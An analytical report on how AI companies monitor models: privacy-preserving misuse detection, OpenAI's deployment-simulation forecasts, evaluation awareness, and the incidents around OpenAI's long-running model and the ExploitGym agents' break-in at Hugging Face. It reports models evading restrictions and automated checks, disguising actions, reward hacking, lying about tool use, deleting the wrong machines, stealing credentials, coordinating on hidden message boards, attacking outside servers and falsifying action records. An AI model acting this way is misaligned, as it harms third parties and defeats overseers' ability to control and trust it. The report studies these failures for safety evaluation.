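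"Zero retention" here means that the AI company itself keeps nothing it can read. Somebody still has to keep the conversations, or at least a record derived from them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold only the alert.

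There are exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so staff can review them, because US law requires it to report them. Its new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. As of September, Anthropic's June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of its most capable models, according to Pragya's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

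Anthropic worked on its system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from large banks. The head of their industry group said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that they wanted to know "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers got zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, while they waited for the system. For those customers, Anthropic was willing to go without the logs it had insisted on in June.

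An early version of the software was released on 23 November. Metz reports that it occasionally scans the stored conversations for 15 minutes and sends the customer details of anything suspicious. OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). On 25 November the company announced that a small group of companies was testing a further step, Private Inference, which isolates conversations in protected hardware even while the model processes them.

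### What neither company has shown

Neither company's announcement gives a detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but the Russian report, which describes the September rollout and the November tests, doesn't mention one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had hardly explained how it would handle false alarms.

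False alarms matter more when the company can't read what its system has flagged. Most flags are likely to be false because serious misuse is rare. Reviewers can pick out the real cases if they can read the conversations. When OpenAI has only a category and a severity, it has to rely on the customer or act on the alert alone, and a legitimate security firm's work can look very much like an attack.

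Relying on the customer makes sense if an employee is misusing the model or somebody has stolen a password, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker, who then receives a detailed warning. The AI company can still cut off access, but it won't have the evidence to help it recognise the same attacker under another name.

It is also unclear how well these systems can connect activity across different customers. Some misuse, like the spam network that Clio found, is visible only across accounts. OpenAI says it can detect coordination across accounts, but doesn't say whether this works when the accounts belong to separate customers, each with its own encryption keys. An attacker with several small business accounts might look harmless in each one.

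Customers have to trust that the system sends back only what the company says it does. Gogia considers the design feasible but thinks verification is the hard part. Protected hardware could help, if outsiders can check which software is running on it.

### Which monitoring needs identifiable data

Measuring something common doesn't require identifying users, and differential privacy barely reduces the measurement's accuracy. If OpenAI counted each of the roughly 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania once, noise at ε = 1 would typically change the total by one or two, far less than the detector's errors would.

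To discover an unexpected problem, a person or model has to read what people wrote, but doesn't have to know who wrote it. Engineers who are debugging can likewise study a conversation that a user submits as feedback without knowing the user's name. However, removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if its contents describe a recognisable person, so privacy in this kind of monitoring depends more on consent, limited access and quick deletion than on formal guarantees.

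Detecting misuse that develops over several requests requires a way to link them. A random label for each account is enough to find the pattern, but stopping the misuse requires tracing the label back to the account. Anthropic's safety version of Clio lets a few staff do this. Differential privacy can't be used for that step because it limits how much any result can depend on one person, and a decision to ban somebody has to depend on what that person did. Somebody has to hold the identifying records, but companies can choose who, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done for business customers.

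## Deployment simulation: replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

An AI company can also use the conversations it keeps to test its next model. In deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, engineers take real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next answer in each, and count how often the answers are unacceptable. They use this count to forecast how the model will behave after release. Because the inputs come from recent real use and aren't invented by testers, distribution shift should be much smaller than in an ordinary test.

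In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's models. The method predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, but its forecasts for the newest model in the study were, on average, no better than assuming no change.

### From a conversation to a forecast

Suppose somebody is planning a kitchen with ChatGPT. After two questions about worktops, they ask what 14 square metres of tiles will cost with tax. The current model answered that question last week, and the method now reuses the question in five steps.

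1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (here, the question about tiles) and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, using software that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
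4. Engineers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grading prompt for each one. An AI grader labels the answers, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real answers from the new model, and engineers compare the result with the forecast.

Software removes account identifiers and personal details before any of this happens.

In the paper's notation, r_c(X → Y) is the rate of misbehaviour c when model X answers conversation openings taken from model Y's users, and r_c(X) is the rate once X is in use. OpenAI can measure r_c(X → Y) before release and uses it to estimate r_c(X).

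For example, let c be hateful content, X be GPT-5.4 and Y be GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate in use was 17.9 flagged answers per 100,000. The simulation forecast a rise to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, but after release the grader flagged 39.0. The paper measures error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so the forecast was off by about 1.6×. A developer who assumed no change would have been off by 2.2×.

Some misbehaviour is so rare that the grader flags no answers. The forecast rate would then be zero, and dividing by it would be impossible. The researchers therefore estimate the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flags in N answers, so that it is always above zero.

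Both the forecast and the realised rate are based on what a grader flagged. If the grader misses the same failures before and after release, the two rates can agree closely and both be too low. A close match is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't show that the grader is accurate.

### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as encouraging users to depend emotionally on the chatbot, and most of the others covered deceptive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

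The data came from ordinary text chats. The researchers left out business customers, API and Codex traffic, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Failures may be different in these cases.

The main comparison was with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used in its safety reports. It consists of real messages that earlier models had answered badly. It covers nine of the content categories, so three new releases give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

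| Size of the real change | Deployment simulation predicted the right direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5× | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Deployment simulation's advantage on large changes is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model in the study had failed a single prompt. The test therefore showed no change each time, and the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. The extremism results are still a weakness of the older test, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is worse.

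Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. These errors matter less, since few developers would delay a launch because a rare failure had become 20% more common.

The forecast rates were also close to the actual rates overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

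That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because a developer could also get a high one by copying the previous model's rates. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the realised rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

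### What they got wrong

The researchers predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score across categories was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

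The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating "facts" that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
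| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The real rate tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The forecast for fabricated facts was a similarly important failure. The simulation predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose.

The scoring rule explains why a few categories decided the overall result. If p is the forecast rate and q is the realised rate, the penalty for a category is

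−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

The penalty is lowest when p equals q, and errors in common categories usually add more to it than errors in rare ones. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation's penalty was about 0.0016 higher on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined, and about 0.001 lower on lying about tools. The differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but the researchers could identify those 11 categories only after the release. Before a release, a developer has 20 forecasts and must decide which of the predicted changes to believe.

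The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaves as though it had searched the web. In the kitchen example, it might multiply the price of the tiles and present the result as something it had looked up. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI considers it a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in training in a way the developer didn't intend. The simulation forecast that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4. Instead it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

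Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the method's third step, the search for new problems. When the researchers ran their auditor on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found this behaviour, so OpenAI would have learned of the problem before the release if it had run the same audit then. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in these ChatGPT releases, so the search has succeeded in the only case available, which was a fairly common failure examined in hindsight.

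For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new misbehaviour in 700,000 real conversations. The researchers conclude that any new misbehaviour probably occurred in fewer than about 3 of every 100,000 answers, but this estimate assumes that the auditor detects anything that appears at least ten times. A strange but harmless-looking behaviour could appear hundreds of times without the auditor flagging it as misbehaviour.

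### How firmly the forecasts were fixed in advance

A forecast is most convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. OpenAI's researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after people had been using the model for weeks. According to the paper, no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods.

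| Forecasts | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. In the final comparison with Challenging Prompts, the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. One correction changed the rate for fabricated facts from 74, a typo, to 267.7. The typo had made the simulation look better than it was.

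OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the April revision. The paper describes the predictions more carefully. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three sets of results, since readers who saw only the final version couldn't have known that the early forecasts did worse against Challenging Prompts.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own users' conversations through it. For any category, the total error then splits into two factors:

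r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor compares openings from GPT-5.2's users with openings from GPT-5.4's users, using the same model and simulator. The second compares simulated and real answers to GPT-5.4's users, so it measures the environment, including the software and tools around the model.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×, so the openings can explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking forecast, and the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. The two kinds of error can also offset each other, so a forecast may sometimes be accurate by luck.

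This is encouraging for OpenAI, because it can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated answers with different software than the software that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. Some differences will be harder to remove, because a model that searches the web in April can't get the results a user would have got in January.

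The small effect of the openings may not last, either. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates only from the 7th to the 21st day after release, when many people were probably still using it as they had used GPT-5.2. They also found that, for a typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts at the time, which may explain some of this variation. They now think it would be better to take openings from the most recent conversations than from a long period.

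### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder for a model to recognise. To check this, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. They also had AI monitors read GPT-5.2's chain of thought for two signs of awareness. One was an explicit statement that its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, was being tested. The other was "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model would be graded or overseen.

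| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
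| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of transcripts from all the traditional tests as evaluations. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations often came from people trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork.

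Real and simulated conversations differ only in the final answer, so their similar scores are less surprising. The result does show that the simulator added no obvious clues of its own. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, an unreleased model continues another model's conversation and might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

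The 5.1% figure reflects what a copy of GPT-5.2 concluded when asked to judge a finished transcript. It doesn't show what the model assumed while writing the answer, or whether a different assumption would have changed the answer. It therefore doesn't establish the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". The AIME results show how far a model's judgement of a transcript can differ from its reasoning and behaviour during the task. GPT-5.2 recognised almost every AIME transcript as a test when asked, but it never mentioned an alignment test while solving the problems, and a mathematics problem has the same solution whether or not it is part of a test.

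There is more reason to worry about alignment tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests. The monitors in OpenAI's study also judged that metagaming often affected GPT-5.2's decisions in alignment tests but almost never in real use. They based this on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision.

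### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying a chat requires only one new answer, but an agent might run hundreds of commands, each depending on the results of the last. Letting an unreleased agent run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another AI model simulate the tools.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to free up space on a server. When the agent tries to list the files, the simulator generates a plausible list. If the agent then tries to delete a colleague's backups, the simulator returns output showing that they are gone and the monitor records a serious failure, but no real backups are deleted.

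The researchers built the simulator from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. It could draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that a command that had failed then could fail again
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of real commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

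To measure realism, the researchers showed another AI model the real and simulated endings of a session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would choose it 50% of the time.

The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might find clues that it missed. Simulated sessions could also look real but have different failure rates, if the simulator's mistakes affect the decisions that matter. The researchers checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past work, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. They could use only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and OpenAI's engineers may give their agents very different work from what customers give theirs.

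### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI has used versions of the method in its safety reports, known as system cards, since GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the forecasts as "still experimental", with "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations led the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

By July, OpenAI had changed how it made predictions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of comparing a simulation with real use. If the simulator makes both models look half as likely to misbehave as they are, the error cancels out. This works for predicting whether rates of misbehavior will rise or fall, but it can't correct the estimated rates themselves.

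The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that unacceptable responses on mental health would fall about 40%. It also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would less often hide its uncertainty or claim to have finished work that it hadn't. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce a change that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for testing many categories, so some of these four changes may be due to chance.

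The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had also contained very little. The simulator has improved since then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for harmful content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, although several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be due to chance.

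The improvements had changed the simulator so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened. It therefore had to skip the fifth step, and said it would prioritize such checks in future. Until it does them regularly, readers of a system card have to trust the forecasts largely on the basis of the GPT-5.4 study.

The most useful forecast in the July report was that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI made this forecast before customers reported deleted data. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size. In one real case, an employee had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others. OpenAI released the model anyway because it considered the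 absolute rates low, and advised users to supervise the agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 past internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged case, someone had asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. GPT-6 Astra searched for login details more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but did better in most other categories.

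There are two reasons to treat the halving with caution. First, GPT-6 Astra seems to have been more aware that it might be under evaluation. Its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model had shown it, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but a model can be aware of a possible evaluation without writing it down.

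OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, partly because the original sessions came from a mixture of models. In that test, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how convincing the simulation was to GPT-6 Astra.

The other reason is that the monitor detects misbehaviour largely by reading a model's chain of thought. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the missing flags could therefore be failures that the monitor didn't detect. OpenAI says highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, so this is more of a problem for detecting subtle deception than for detecting deleted files.

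### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because it depends on OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that Anthropic's outside partners used to try out their questions. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations.

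Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful given that the conversations were two or three years old, but an auditor relying on them would still get more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

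Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations couldn't have contained it. But the overall correlation with real rates was 0.65, and forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times as large by one measure. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they give for all misaligned behaviour, so a few extreme cases may be responsible. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

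Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour grew only from 3.6× to 4.0×. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

They also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. One possible explanation is that everyday behaviour is a good guide to behaviour in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that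 Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 800 million people each sent ChatGPT ten messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen about 40,000 times a week. Replaying more conversations helps, but even a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

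Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a serious failure is likely, then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about doses of medicine. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them. If engineers instead replay 100,000 conversations about doses and find 20 dangerous answers, the failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 5,000, and the estimated rate across all conversations is 1 in 5 million. The method works only for dangers people have thought of, so it gives up part of the advantage of random sampling.

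Each replay also stops after one answer. In early experiments, the researchers saw no clear improvement from simulating several turns. But the earlier part of every conversation still comes from the old model, so the test can't show how a user would respond to weeks of using the new one. A replay might have revealed the sycophancy of April 2025, which was common in everyday chats, if the auditor had recognised it as a fault. It would have been less likely to show which users came to depend on the flattery. It would also have missed the server faults that affected Claude that August, because they arose in the systems serving users and not in the model.

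The hardest limitation to overcome is that the openings contain only what people thought was worth asking the old model. Someone whose coding agent usually fails after an hour won't give it a week's work. If the next model can work for a week, users will start giving it jobs that have no counterpart in the old conversations, and replaying more of those conversations won't show how the model handles such jobs.

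## OpenAI's long-running model and the Hugging Face breach: limited use inside a laboratory

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods, the same one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring, and it acted outside its permissions in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew it, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

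OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What limited use revealed

When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal evaluation, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's rules called for posting them publicly. After about an hour, the model got past the restrictions and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

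In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and carried on. Its comments to the user described this evasion openly, so anyone reading them could have spotted the problem.

The check failed because it assessed each action separately. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its draft accounts private. The agent reads the accounts, writes a summary and updates the company's website. Each step may be permitted, but together they publish the accounts. A model that works for longer can try more of these combinations.

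### The corrections and the replay

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the long-running model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer.

A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. This leaves the decision to someone who wants the job finished and may have grown used to false alarms. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

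Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, how many unwanted actions occurred or what share the monitor caught.

Like deployment simulation, these replays don't reproduce events exactly, partly because the model's choices vary from run to run. Suppose the model misbehaves in 30% of runs of a certain kind, and engineers pick 20 runs in which it misbehaved. If they repeat all 20 without changing anything, they should expect misbehaviour in only about six. Less misbehaviour in a replay is therefore weak evidence of improvement, unless engineers also repeat the runs with the old safeguards. OpenAI also already knew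 about the situations it replayed, so the replay provides little evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

In one case graded as low severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI based that grade on the outcome, it might have graded the same decision as more serious if the command had worked.

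OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't use the 3/n rule to estimate how high the failure rate might still be. It also doesn't give the dates of the pause or mention an outside check. The account is good evidence that a limited stage can reveal failures before a wider release, but much weaker evidence that the corrections worked.

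### How a test reached Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. In its first disclosure of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said the disabled safeguards included the protections it had just described for long-running models.

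Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. In its accounts of the breach, OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the long-running model that staff had used. GPT-5.6 Sol, already available to customers in a version with more safeguards, was also involved. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an outside investigation, puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

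Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR and the research group Redwood Research, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives the best account of the incident's scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

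Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Within hours, the agents found a general way to cheat. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

Hugging Face thought the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to its reconstruction of the attack, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check that worried the agents, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Evaluation awareness made these agents behave worse, because they were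 trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, whereas the usual concern is that it improves behaviour during a test.

The message board also undermines the 3/n rule's assumption of independence, because one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Some agents refused to take part, and a few called the attack unethical in their reasoning. Testing agents one at a time might have recorded many such refusals without showing what the group would do.

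Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered its public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and reported the attack to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines instead.

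### Eight weeks of warnings

The table draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
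| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | OpenAI asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data |
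| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials its agents had taken | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. Hugging Face had found the attack by itself and publicly disclosed it four days earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered its involvement when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

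Even then, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of that attack. Without this activity, the company might have taken longer to discover what the other agents had done.

### Why monitoring did not stop the attack

At the time, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most of the work that staff gave to coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often described their plans plainly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident, so this case is an easier test for the current monitors than a new incident would be.

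An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June staff traced the activity to the right evaluation and let it continue. The evaluation was meant to find security problems, which probably made the agents' behaviour seem less alarming. The team that had seen the message board in May had information that the people handling the July outage needed.

Agents can also target the monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful attempts to make the record of an agent's actions inaccurate. They didn't see agents alter the original record behind the transcripts. If agents learned to do that, monitoring whole sequences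 of actions would become much less reliable.

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have made the attack much less likely. In early experiments, ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The test was therefore more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it makes containment during the test more important than containment after release.

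Outsiders have verified only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company and took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the damage and OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators said that their report discloses every redaction important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

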